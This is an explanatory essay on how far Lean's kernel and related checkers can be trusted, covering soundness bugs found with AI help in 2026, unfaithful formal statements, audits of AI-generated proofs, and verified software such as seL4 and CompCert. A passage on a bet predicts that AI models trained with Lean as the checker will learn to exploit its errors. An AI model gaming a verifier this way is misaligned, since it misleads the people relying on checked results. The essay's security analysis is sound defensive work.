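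Most ordinary mathematics in Lean uses up to three standard axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Classical.choice` picks a member from any type that has one, and `Quot.sound` lets users treat related objects as equal, as with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. The small theorem `chain` uses none of them. If a theorem's list of axioms includes any other name, trusting the theorem requires trusting that extra assumption too.

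The listing has limits as a defense against cheating. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) pointed out that the command is user-interface code that may have bugs of its own, and that a tool for untrusted proofs should also compare the proved statement with a reference copy. Such a tool now exists, under the name comparator. Lean's reference manual describes four increasingly strict checks:

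| Check | What it adds | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double check | Catches gaps and honest mistakes in the theorem itself | That the results it uses are complete, and their axioms sound |
| `#print axioms` | Reveals placeholders and extra axioms in everything the theorem uses | That the authors of the libraries are honest |
| lean4checker | Runs stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches code that added a theorem without a check | That nobody tampered with the stored files or changed how Lean reads the statement |
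| Comparator with an external checker | Builds the proof in isolation and compares its statement with a trusted copy | The trusted copy, the isolation, comparator itself, Lean's logic, and that no bug affects all the checkers at once |

The manual recommends the last check only for high-risk cases, but it counts any unreviewed AI-generated proof as possibly malicious, and there are now a great many of these.

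### What formal proofs cost

The kernel can check a proof like that of `chain` almost instantly, and most research proofs also take little computing to check. Proofs that work through huge numbers of cases take much more. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10<sup>14</sup>* (2026) concerns the conjecture that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful. A number is powerful if each of its prime factors occurs at least twice, as in 8 and 9. The proof for numbers below 10<sup>14</sup> consists of 3,524 certificates, too many for the free allowances of the online services that rerun checks whenever the code changes. Those services recheck the surrounding theorems, but for the certificates readers have to rely on stored records or pay for the computing themselves.

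Writing formal proofs has taken far more work than checking them. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein, 2025) quotes a 2008 benchmark of one week of work per textbook page, and a 2014 estimate that an expert could formalize half a page to a page in a long, uninterrupted day. In 2013, a team of 15 published a formal proof of the odd-order theorem, a result about finite groups. The original proof filled 255 pages, and the formal version took more than 150,000 lines.

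Bernstein thinks that line counts like this scare mathematicians off unnecessarily. He started as a beginner and spent a few weeks per paper on formal proofs for four papers, compared with about three months per paper on the rest of the work. The proofs for one of the papers took 9,951 lines. These four were favorable cases, and he estimates that for two other papers, formalizing the background mathematics alone would take a few months each.

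AI has since greatly reduced the human labor. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026) reports on a project at the University of California, Los Angeles that formalizes numerical estimates in number theory. In June 2026 Tao, a mathematician there, wrote that AI was completing almost every task he posted within hours. A few weeks earlier, volunteers who knew both number theory and Lean had needed weeks to claim and finish such tasks. AI's output can be very long. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, according to *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security firm Trail of Bits. No one will referee that by hand, so confidence in the proof depends almost entirely on the checker.

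### The bugs of summer 2026

A soundness bug lets the kernel accept a proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Any theorem can then be proved, because every statement follows from `False`. Nobody ever reported such a bug in the kernel of the previous version, Lean 3. In 2026, with AI models available to search for them, people found several in two months.

Patrick Hulin found the first bug in the series with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers released a fix on July 22. According to Lean's notes on version 4.32.1 (2026), a malicious program could exploit the bug only while running in the same process as the kernel. A program running there could already cheat in cruder ways, and the bug did not affect comparator.

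The second bug attracted much more attention. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Mathematicians have been trying to prove it for most of a century. Kumar's disproof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of Nanoda accepted it.

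*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes at length from a postmortem by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura. The kernel had skipped a type check on part of certain complicated inductive types. Nanoda did make that check, but it had an unrelated bug: it failed to verify a name in another kind of expression. The proof exploited both bugs. Jeremy Chen had reported the Nanoda bug earlier, and the version current at the time already contained the fix. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The Lean developers pushed a fix within an hour and, according to Lean's notes on version 4.32.2 (2026), released it the same day. This bug did affect comparator. Kumar believes the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the Nanoda report.

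The developers then looked for similar problems. Lean's notes on version 4.33.0 (2026), from August 10, list three further soundness fixes, one of which affected people who used comparator without an external checker. Lean's notes on version 4.34.0 (2026), from September 14, describe three more ways to prove `False`, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported after using the company's internal models. In one, the kernel's result could depend on which comparisons it had made earlier. In another, an incomplete test let the kernel skip a safeguard, and Nanoda accepted the resulting proof too. The third was a memory error in the software the kernel runs on. All three required deliberately constructed input, so they threatened people who check strangers' proofs much more than people who write their own.

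Trail of Bits found a different kind of flaw, also with GPT-5.6, and published it in September. Lean can prove some facts by running compiled code instead of having the kernel compute the result step by step. For one string function, the compiled code and the logical definition could give different answers. This produced a contradiction, from which Trail of Bits derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, with blue check marks. The kernel worked correctly, and `#print axioms` showed an extra assumption about the compiled code. The developers merged a fix for the memory problem behind the flaw about three hours after the report, and fixing the remaining mismatch took five days.

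### Does trust only move to other software?

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and reusing its proof. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, renew the argument in response to OpenAI's release of 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, of which Lean had checked 162. In their view, machine checking hides the need for trust behind layers of software. A reader has to trust the model that produced the argument, its translation into Lean, Lean's kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system underneath. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 demonstration that a compiler can insert malicious behavior that nobody would find by reading a program's source code.

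The model doesn't belong on that list, because a proof that the kernel rightly accepts is valid no matter who or what produced it. DeMillo and Lipton also point out that OpenAI withdrew or revised several manuscripts because of errors, but most of the manuscripts had no Lean proof, so this is weak evidence against Lean. They are right about the lower layers, since the memory error reported in September was underneath the kernel, where a mathematician reading the kernel's rules would never have found it. The bugs also contradict the claim DeMillo and Lipton quote from Lean's home page, that the kernel guarantees "absolute correctness".

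Defenders of formal proof first point out that there are several kernels, written by different people. DeMillo and Lipton reply that Nanoda failed on the Collatz proof because of "shared architectural blind spots". According to the postmortem, the two bugs were unrelated. But the critics' description does fit the September bug that affected both programs. It also fits lean4lean, another Lean checker, which had the Collatz bug because its developers had adapted that part from the official kernel. As with panels of language models, a second checker adds protection only to the extent that its errors differ from the first's. Even when the errors are unrelated, the protection is limited, because a producer who knows about both can combine them in one proof.

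A second answer is to prove the kernel itself correct. Kumar is a co-author of Candle, a proof checker that comes with such a proof. lean4lean is an ongoing project to produce one for Lean, and complicated inductive types, where the Collatz bug occurred, are among the last parts left. A finished proof would rule out a large class of programming errors, but it would still depend on assumptions. Bernstein mentions John Harrison's 2006 proof that the logic of HOL Light is consistent. His proof assumes an axiom about very large infinite sets, and HOL Light itself checked it.

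Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's kernel has too much in it. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on his blog Machine Logic, he says he isn't gloating about the Collatz bug, because Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too, but he asks why inductive types and recursive functions need to be in the kernel. In Isabelle and HOL Light, code outside the kernel builds them from more basic notions, and the kernel checks each step. A mistake in that code normally makes a proof fail, while the same mistake in Lean's kernel can lead to a false theorem. Lean keeps complete proof terms and lets the kernel run recursive functions directly, which makes it convenient to write programs and prove things about them in the same language. Paulson's design seems safer, but it requires more work outside the kernel, and moving Lean to it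 now would be a huge undertaking.

DeMillo and Lipton's most serious worry is that one false theorem could enter a shared library and corrupt everything that people later build on it. After fixing a bug in the kernel, a library's developers can run every stored proof through it again, and a proof that depended on the bug will normally fail. No journal could ask its referees to reread every article since 1950 because of a newly discovered fallacy. Rechecking only works for bugs that somebody has found, however.

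The remaining defense is that people can inspect a suspicious proof. In 2026 two specialists in formal methods bet $256 on how well that will work. One, who also works in cybersecurity, predicts that within a year somebody will post an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes comparator but is wrong, and that experienced Lean users will need at least 48 hours to find the flaw. He expects AI companies to train models with Lean as the checker, and models trained this way often learn to exploit a checker's errors. The other, who programs Lean's tools, also expects models to cheat but thinks the Lean community will catch them sooner. Exploits tend to need conspicuous code, and investigators can export a proof as plain data and examine it in many ways. For example, the elaborator immediately rejects the faulty definition in the Collatz proof when it is written out as ordinary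 Lean code.

The bet tests more than the kernel, because a correct proof of a subtly wrong statement would also count. It can't detect the worst outcome, a false proof that fools everyone for the whole year, because the optimist would then collect the money.

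## Whether a formal statement says what was meant

Lean's kernel can certify that a formal statement has been proved, but not that it is the theorem the mathematician had in mind, because the kernel isn't given the informal statement. A *faithful formalization* is a formal statement with the same meaning as the informal one. Somebody has to compare the two statements to find out whether a formalization is faithful.

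### The extreme value theorem in three versions

According to the extreme value theorem, every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A set of real numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary points, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, compare three ways of stating this in Lean, all of which Lean accepts as well-formed. The faithful version is:

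```lean
theorem extreme_value {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

*Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) explains that the final colon separates the objects and assumptions from the conclusion. The objects are a set *K* of real numbers and a function *f*. The assumptions are that *K* is compact, that it has at least one member and that *f* is continuous on it. In the conclusion, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every", so the last line means that *K* contains a point *x* where the value of *f* is at least as large as its value at every point *y* in *K*.

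If you delete `(hne : K.Nonempty)`, the theorem becomes false. The empty set is compact, and every function is continuous on it, so the edited theorem would imply that the empty set contains a point. A translator could easily make this mistake, since the English sentence omits the word "nonempty", which mathematicians assume without thinking.

Swapping the two quantifiers in the original conclusion gives

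```lean
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

Now *x* may depend on *y*, so one can always choose *x* = *y*, and the theorem reduces to *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*y*). It holds for every function on every set, even *f*(*x*) = *x* on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, where *f* has no maximum.

Someone will probably notice the error in the version without "nonempty", because nobody can prove that version and an automatic prover may well disprove it. The version with swapped quantifiers has a very short proof, which the kernel will rightly accept, and a project could then record the extreme value theorem as proved.

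### When 3/2 equals 1

Terence Tao's *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (2026) describes a case from January 2026. A collaborative project on prime numbers needed an inequality containing *n*<sup>3/2</sup>. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had translated it into Lean, and the AI prover AlphaProof quickly proved it. Then a participant pointed out that Lean had treated the 3 and the 2 as natural numbers. Division of natural numbers in Lean rounds down, so 3/2 was 1, and AlphaProof had proved an inequality about *n*<sup>1</sup>. Tao blamed himself for not reviewing Copilot's translation carefully enough. The translation had compiled, meaning Lean accepted it as well-formed, and it "looked" right.

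Lean has other conventions like this, because its functions have to return a value for every input. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero gives 0. A reader who doesn't know these conventions can misjudge a statement that looks normal. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) discusses an AI translation of the fact that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, defines the inverse of any non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets all the conditions but does not contain the identity matrix, so the formal statement is false. Three human reviewers graded its faithfulness at 10, 5 and 2.

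Checklists can help with such traps. The one in *CriticLean* (2025) includes checks of whether each variable ranges over the right kind of number, whether a sequence starts at *a*<sub>0</sub> or *a*<sub>1</sub>, and whether the translator has added conditions that mathematicians leave unstated, such as that a divisor is nonzero.

Tao calls the episode a minor speed bump. A person would probably have noticed that the inequality was suspiciously easy to prove, while an AI tool may not. But he expects the error would have surfaced anyway once somebody tried to use the inequality elsewhere in the project, as long as the final theorems were stated correctly. That condition matters because no later step uses the final theorems, so a mistake in the statement of one can survive until a reader notices it.

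### How often formalizations are wrong

Even experts make these mistakes fairly often. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading journal in Lean, without the proofs. They wrote every statement by hand and reviewed each one in depth, then had two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, look for remaining errors. The models found nothing mathematically significant for 32 papers, but for 11 they found formalization mistakes that the human reviewers had missed.

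For the other 7 papers, the audits found that the published theorem itself was false because it lacked an assumption. Most of these omissions are trivial. One paper, whose authors include Tao, omits the requirement that a certain set be nonempty, as in the extreme value theorem.

After expert review, 22% of these statements still contained a mistake. The rate might be higher for typical research, because 36 of the 50 theorems were in the easiest of five grades of difficulty for formalization. Browning and colleagues corrected these mistakes before publishing the dataset and know of no others. By October 2, 2026, outsiders had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 statements. A proof shows that a statement is true, but the statement could still be weaker than the paper's theorem.

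Browning and colleagues also report that Formal Conjectures, a repository consisting mainly of open problems stated in Lean, contained 3,604 statements and had merged 511 fixes for misformalizations. These counts don't give an error rate, since one statement may need several fixes and nobody knows how many errors remain. Errors are also harder to notice in open problems than in known theorems. If nobody can prove a known theorem in Lean, people suspect the statement, but they expect an open problem to be hard to prove. Some errors are found only when an AI system produces an absurdly easy solution. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that the AI prover Aristotle did this with a problem by Paul Erdős. The Lean version of the problem was weaker than what Erdős had intended.

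AI translators have made many more mistakes, at least until recently. Zhang and colleagues had eight systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each graded its faithfulness at 9 or 10 out of 10. For every system, more translations compiled than were accepted, with a gap of 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. In a separate audit of 59 translations by the AI system Aristotle, this procedure agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 91.5% of the time.

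The best of the eight systems also had the largest gap between the share of translations that compiled and the share that were accepted. It was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Mathlib and try again after reading Lean's error messages. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements and were accepted for 57.7%. Human reviewers checked all 67 translations that compiled but were rejected, and a majority of the reviewers confirmed that 54 were wrong.

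The error messages account for much of the difference. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, of which 45 met the standard for faithfulness. With error messages, it produced 203, of which 127 met the standard. The messages nearly tripled the number of faithful translations, but the number of unfaithful ones that compiled rose from 9 to 76. A model that keeps editing a statement until it compiles in Lean may change what the statement means.

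Newer models do far better. Working without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each produced translations that compiled for about 95% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83%. Other AI models reviewed the 54 rejections and attributed only 4 to translation errors, and the rest to the judge or to flaws in the textbook statements. This is the base-rate problem in reverse, since a judge's rejections become less reliable as unfaithful translations become rarer. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of its rejections are justified, but if only 1% are unfaithful, 8% are. The two new models' error rates are unknown because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Opus 5.5 was also one of the reviewers, and both new models may have seen the textbooks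 in training.

Benchmarks for AI provers contain unfaithful statements too. In June 2026, Ammanamanchi and colleagues published results from automatic checks on 13 versions of five such benchmarks, containing about 10,000 problems in total. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, for example about divisions without an assumption that the divisor isn't zero. For 398 of these, the software could certify a defect, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn against reading the totals as error rates, because several versions are copies of the same benchmark. More than half of the certified defects also come from a single benchmark, ProverBench, and most of these are apparently axioms declared in it.

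These defects can make scores too low or too high. Two AI provers solved none of 20 problems whose statements were certifiably flawed. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements, one prover solved 3 and the other 2. Other flawed statements are weaker than the original problem and therefore easier to prove. Correcting a set of these lowered the provers' scores.

Specialists can also misjudge individual cases. The study's first example is an exercise about finite-dimensional vector spaces, and its Lean version omits "finite-dimensional". Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the theorem needs this assumption. However, the theorem also holds in infinite dimensions given the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, so the Lean version is true and more general than the exercise.

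Mohammad and Sheikh propose to detect unfaithful statements automatically by testing whether they have the expected consequences. They report that their method catches about 90% of the errors in a benchmark where they planted the errors themselves. One miss they acknowledge involved the informal statement that a structure-preserving map between groups is injective (sends different elements to different elements) if it sends only the identity to the identity. The formal version replaced groups with monoids, which need not have inverses, and the method classified it as faithful. Mohammad and Sheikh treat this as a difference of convention, but it is more serious than that, because the monoid version is false. For example, a map can send 0 to "false" and every positive whole number to "true", with addition becoming "or". Only 0 goes to the identity, "false", but 1 and 2 both go to "true".

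### What a reader can skip

To know what a formal proof establishes, a reader has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but can skip the proof, because the kernel checks it. Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme case, because the statement fits on one line: if *n* is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup>. The statement uses only the definitions of whole numbers, addition and powers.

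Other theorems need far more preparation before anyone can state them formally. Browning and colleagues graded 207 recent papers by how hard it would be to formalize the main statement. Some theorems about finite groups were easy to state, although their proofs depend on a classification that fills more than ten thousand pages. But 30 of the papers rely on concepts whose definitions alone would take a major research project to formalize.

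Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers uses problems with short statements, which should need mostly existing Mathlib definitions and perhaps a page of extra setup. People review each new problem before it enters the benchmark, and software can then check any number of proposed proofs.

Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, measured how much material a reader can skip. For each main theorem, they counted the declarations (named items in a Lean project, such as theorems and definitions) that it depends on, directly or through other declarations. They then removed those it depends on only through proofs, leaving everything that can affect the meaning of the statement. They excluded Mathlib and Lean's standard library, assuming that the definitions there are correct.

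| Project | Declarations per theorem before | Left to review | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem | 213–315 | 1–2 | 99% |
| Carleson's theorem (Fourier series) | 885–1,963 | 5–105 | 96.2% |
| Brownian motion | 46–227 | 2–14 | 94.4% |
| Physics library | 29–337 | 11–94 | 69.0% |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (milestones) | 4–31 | 1–16 | 59.8% |
| XMSS (digital signatures) | 9–45 | 8–22 | 27.3% |

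In the first three projects, most declarations are steps in proofs, so readers can ignore 94–99% of them. Where only one declaration remains, the theorem's statement uses only library definitions. XMSS is a cryptographic scheme for signing digital documents, and its formalization consists largely of definitions. To understand a theorem about a signature scheme, readers need to know exactly how the scheme works and what counts as breaking it, so they can't skip most of those definitions.

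The percentages make XMSS look worse than it is. Readers have 8 to 22 declarations left to read for its theorems, compared with 105 for one of the intermediate results in the Carleson project. The percentage reduction shows how much reading formal proof saves, but the number of declarations left is a better guide to how much work remains. That number is still a rough guide, because Yanahama and Sannai didn't measure reading time, and one definition may take far longer to understand than another. Readers also have to know what the library's definitions mean, as the example of the matrix inverses shows.

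### The audit of OpenAI's ten results

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced ten AI-generated results on open problems, from sphere packing to quantum games. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote Lean proofs. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi cautions that Lean proofs don't guarantee that the results prove what they assert.

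*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines 18 assessments of the ten results and distinguishes three things that are easy to confuse. The *formal theorem* is the statement in Lean, the *published theorem* is the statement in the manuscript, and the *advertised claim* is what OpenAI says the result achieves. The kernel verifies only the formal theorem. A reader has to check whether the formal and published theorems mean the same thing, and judging the advertised claim also requires knowledge of the earlier literature.

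The result on Connes's rigidity conjecture shows how the three can differ. The conjecture is that certain infinite groups are uniquely determined by an algebraic object built from them. OpenAI advertised a disproof, which requires only one pair of different groups with the same object. The formal theorem is stronger, since it asserts an infinite family of such groups. A mathematician who also used AI later found a pair, in a separate paper. That pair supports the advertised disproof but doesn't confirm the infinite family.

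The doubts about the result on Ehrhart's volume conjecture concern the manuscript. One reviewer asked for a major revision because several steps were too compressed to check. Nobody has found an error, but Sienicki and Sienicki consider the verification incomplete. If the Lean statement of the theorem matches the written one and the kernel worked correctly, the theorem is true even if the written argument has a gap. Comparing the two statements would then do more to establish the result than filling in the missing steps, though mathematicians would still need those steps to understand why it is true.

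Some advertised claims have no formal counterpart. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Lean can't check this historical claim. For the result on arithmetic circuits, the reviewers think the proofs are very probably correct, but they want the manuscript to distinguish the new constructions more clearly from the established methods behind them. Scientific American reports that many experts who read the announcement's nearly 250-page paper in detail grew frustrated, and it judges the model to be far behind humans in academic rigor.

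The audit found no confirmed substantive error in any of the main results. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the 18 assessments don't come from 18 independent reviewers, they vary in depth, and only some compare the manuscript with the Lean statements. Sienicki and Sienicki also organized the review project, wrote part of the material they evaluate, and acknowledge that they aren't independent of it.

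One of the objections they withdrew was their own, made while assessing the result on quantum games. They thought they had found a mistake in a condition on the probability of failure. The manuscript marked failure with a bar over a symbol, but software had dropped the bar when extracting the text from the PDF, so the condition appeared to be about the probability of success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula but didn't apply to the one in the manuscript.

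People make such comparisons much more slowly than AI produces results. According to the Russian-language news report *722 теоремы от ИИ* (2026), the average problem in OpenAI's October release of 722 results took the equivalent of about three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro. Browning and colleagues needed ten months to state 50 theorems, and 11 of their statements still contained mistakes.

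## From mathematics to software: proving programs correct

If a formal statement is faithful, a kernel can settle whether its proof is correct. The closest thing to this outside mathematics is program verification, in which people prove that software meets its specification, often using the same proof assistants. Programs, like proofs, are texts with an exact meaning, but they also run on physical machines, and people keep changing them.

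### What makes formal mathematics checkable

Formal mathematics has six features that make its results unusually easy to check:

1. The claim is complete. The statement and its definitions contain everything that bears on whether the claim is true.
2. The claim is short compared with the evidence. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, while Anthropic's formal proof of it has 13 million.
3. The rules are fixed in advance. Lean's logic is the same for every theorem, and nobody can plead for an exception.
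4. The check is mechanical and repeatable. Anyone can run the kernel on the same file and should get the same verdict.
5. Results last, so people can build on them. A theorem proved today will still be true in a century, and later proofs can use it without proving it again.
6. The verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or on the state of the world. A stranger's proof counts as much as a famous mathematician's, and no measurement or event can overturn it.

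Because of the third feature, the kernel bugs of 2026 also caused little dispute about the proofs themselves. The rules were already written down, so everyone could agree that Lean had accepted proofs it should have rejected.

### Stating what a program should do

A program's specification usually has two parts. The *precondition* is what must be true of the input before the program starts, and the *postcondition* is what must be true when it finishes. A division routine, for example, might have the precondition that the divisor isn't zero. If somebody calls the routine with a divisor of zero, a proof of its correctness guarantees nothing about the result.

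For a sorting routine, the postcondition can't just be that the output is in ascending order, since a routine that always returns an empty list would meet it. Requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input rules out the empty list. It may still be too weak, though. If "the same numbers" only means that every number in one list occurs in the other, a routine could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The postcondition has to be that the output is in order and is a rearrangement of the input, with each number occurring as often as before. In Lean, this becomes a theorem like any other:

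```lean
theorem sort_correct (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort xs).Perm xs
```

Here `Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that no number is larger than one that comes after it, and `Perm` means that one list is a rearrangement of the other. Even this theorem leaves out speed, which users care about. A routine that tries every arrangement until it finds one in order would satisfy the theorem, but it might take longer than the age of the universe to sort 30 numbers.

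To prove such a theorem about a program with a loop, one needs a statement that is true every time the loop begins another pass, however many passes there are. This is a *loop invariant*. One simple sorting method goes through the list from left to right and moves each number leftward until the number before it is no larger. Let *i* be how many numbers it has dealt with so far. A suitable invariant is that the first *i* numbers are in ascending order and the whole list is a rearrangement of the input. The proof then has three steps:

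1. At the start, *i* is 0 and the list is still the input, so the invariant holds.
2. If the invariant holds at the beginning of a pass, the pass puts the next number in its place among the first *i*, so the first *i* + 1 are now in order. Moving a number doesn't create or destroy any, so the list is still a rearrangement of the input.
3. When the loop ends, *i* is the length of the list. The invariant now covers the whole list, which makes it the same as the postcondition.

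One also has to show that the loop ends. It does, because *i* grows by one with each pass and the list is finite.

*Program Verification* describes the general method. People attach statements like these to chosen points in the program. Examining every path from one point to the next then reduces the program's correctness to a set of formulas to prove. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, McCarthy (1989) traces the idea to small proofs by Alan Turing and John von Neumann in the 1940s and credits Robert Floyd with its general form in 1967.

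### seL4 and CompCert

Two projects showed that the method works on software people actually use. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that controls memory and which programs may communicate. (It is unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel.) CompCert is a compiler that translates C programs into instructions for a processor. Most of the sizes below come from the computer scientist Alastair Donaldson's (2026) memoir of his work on program proof and testing.

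| | seL4 | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 8,700 lines of C, plus 600 of assembly code | About 6,000 lines |
| Specification | About 4,900 lines | About 4,000 lines defining the languages involved |
| Proof | About 200,000 lines, including libraries | About 32,000 lines |

The seL4 team, an Australian group now called Trustworthy Systems, finished its first proof in 2009. The proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's lines of C and left out the assembly code and the code that starts the system. The whole project, from design to proof, took about 25 person-years. The team spent little more than two of these writing the kernel and about 20 on the proof, including nine on tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The team estimated that doing the same for another kernel would take eight person-years in total, about twice the effort of ordinary development.

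The team's work produced a proof that the C code can do only what the specification allows. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes, never enters an infinite loop and can't be subverted by malformed requests. By the time the team began proving things about the C code, students had used the kernel in their projects and programmers were adapting it to another type of processor. This had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof work revealed another 144. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of proof, because neither the students nor the programmers were searching systematically for bugs, but a ratio of nine to one is large even allowing for that.

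Most of the proof effort went into invariants. The team proved over 150 of them, some as simple as "there is no object at address 0" and others relating distant parts of the system.

The specification is much harder to review than a typical theorem. Written in the same notation, it is a third as long as the C code, and a reader has to understand all of it to know what the proof establishes. The first stage of the proof also led to some 300 changes in the specification. About half of the changes made at this stage fixed mistakes in the design, and the rest made the proof easier.

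CompCert's main claim is that the compiled program behaves as the original C program would. This requires an exact definition of what programs in C and in the processor's language do. These definitions can be wrong because CompCert's developers had to describe existing languages and processors, rather than choose the rules as people do in mathematics.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs, then compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

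CompCert's bugs, however, were all outside the proof. Six were in the front end, which reads the C program and had not been proved correct. In one, CompCert got the comparison −1 ≤ 1 wrong because it mishandled C's rules about when a number can be negative. Two more bugs came from the description of the PowerPC processor. One kind of instruction has only 16 bits for a certain number, but the description omitted this limit, so CompCert could produce an instruction with a number that didn't fit. The proof was valid for a processor without the limit. In practice, another program, the assembler, caught the oversized numbers.

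Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in the proved middle part of CompCert, even though they spent about six processor-years looking and had tuned Csmith to find bugs in that part of a compiler. All the other compilers had such bugs. The team did find bugs in the unproved part of CompCert's own front end, and this contrast is even more telling because it can't be due to a difference between development teams. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover more of the front end.

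Both projects used proof assistants that check every step mechanically. Some other tools ask the programmer for specifications and invariants and leave the rest to an automatic solver, which makes proofs much less work but also less repeatable. Donaldson explains that just renaming a variable can make a successful proof fail or time out. Amazon Web Services reported that code in its production projects stopped passing after small, seemingly unrelated edits. These false rejections don't let bad code through, but in one Amazon project they became frequent enough to delay releases.

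### A proved version of zlib

zlib is a compression library that a vast number of programs use. In 2026, ten AI agents wrote a version of it in Lean, called lean-zip, and proved theorems about it without human help. One of the main theorems is that if you compress any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompress the result, you get the original data back.

This theorem has the same weakness as the first version of the sorting specification. Two routines that return their input unchanged would satisfy it, although they compress nothing. It also covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker would send a file made some other way. lean-zip comes with further theorems about the individual stages of compression, so the proof as a whole is stronger than this one theorem.

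*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of more or less random inputs. A programmer gave an AI agent standard bug-finding tools and the code, with all the theorems and documentation removed so that the agent wouldn't know the code was supposed to be correct. About 106 million runs over 19 hours turned up two bugs.

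One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens archive files, which the agents had proved nothing about. Every ZIP file records the size of its contents. lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking the number, so a 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes made it crash. The ordinary unzip program first compares the recorded size with the actual size of the file.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes. If *n* was the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum was too large to fit and wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes, and the program could write far past the end of them. All versions of Lean 4 up to that point had this bug. The theorems about lean-zip are still true, because they are about mathematical functions. The program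 that people run is a translation of those functions into machine code, and it depends on the runtime.

The fuzzing found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. The proofs are probably only part of the reason, because Lean's design prevents most memory errors even in programs with no proofs. The tools also checked mainly for crashes and memory errors, so they might have missed wrong output that didn't cause a crash.

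### Proofs written by AI

lean-zip would have been a remarkable project for a human team a few years earlier. Donaldson, who gave up most of his work on program proof for fuzzing around 2015 because proofs wouldn't scale, thinks that the AI models of late 2025 changed the situation. With their help he completed a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had never used before. He adds the usual caution that a proof checker catches a model's mistakes in the proof but not in the specification.

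*Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026), published by the company Runtime Verification, presents a more detailed case, an AI-assisted rewrite of the Linux code that reads a webcam's description of its video formats. The original code had contained two serious memory errors, reported 16 years apart, and attackers had used the second to help unlock phones. The team rewrote the code in Rust, a language that prevents most such errors, and compared the old and new versions on about 54,000 inputs until they found no more differences. Then they translated the Rust code into Lean and used AI systems to prove properties of it.

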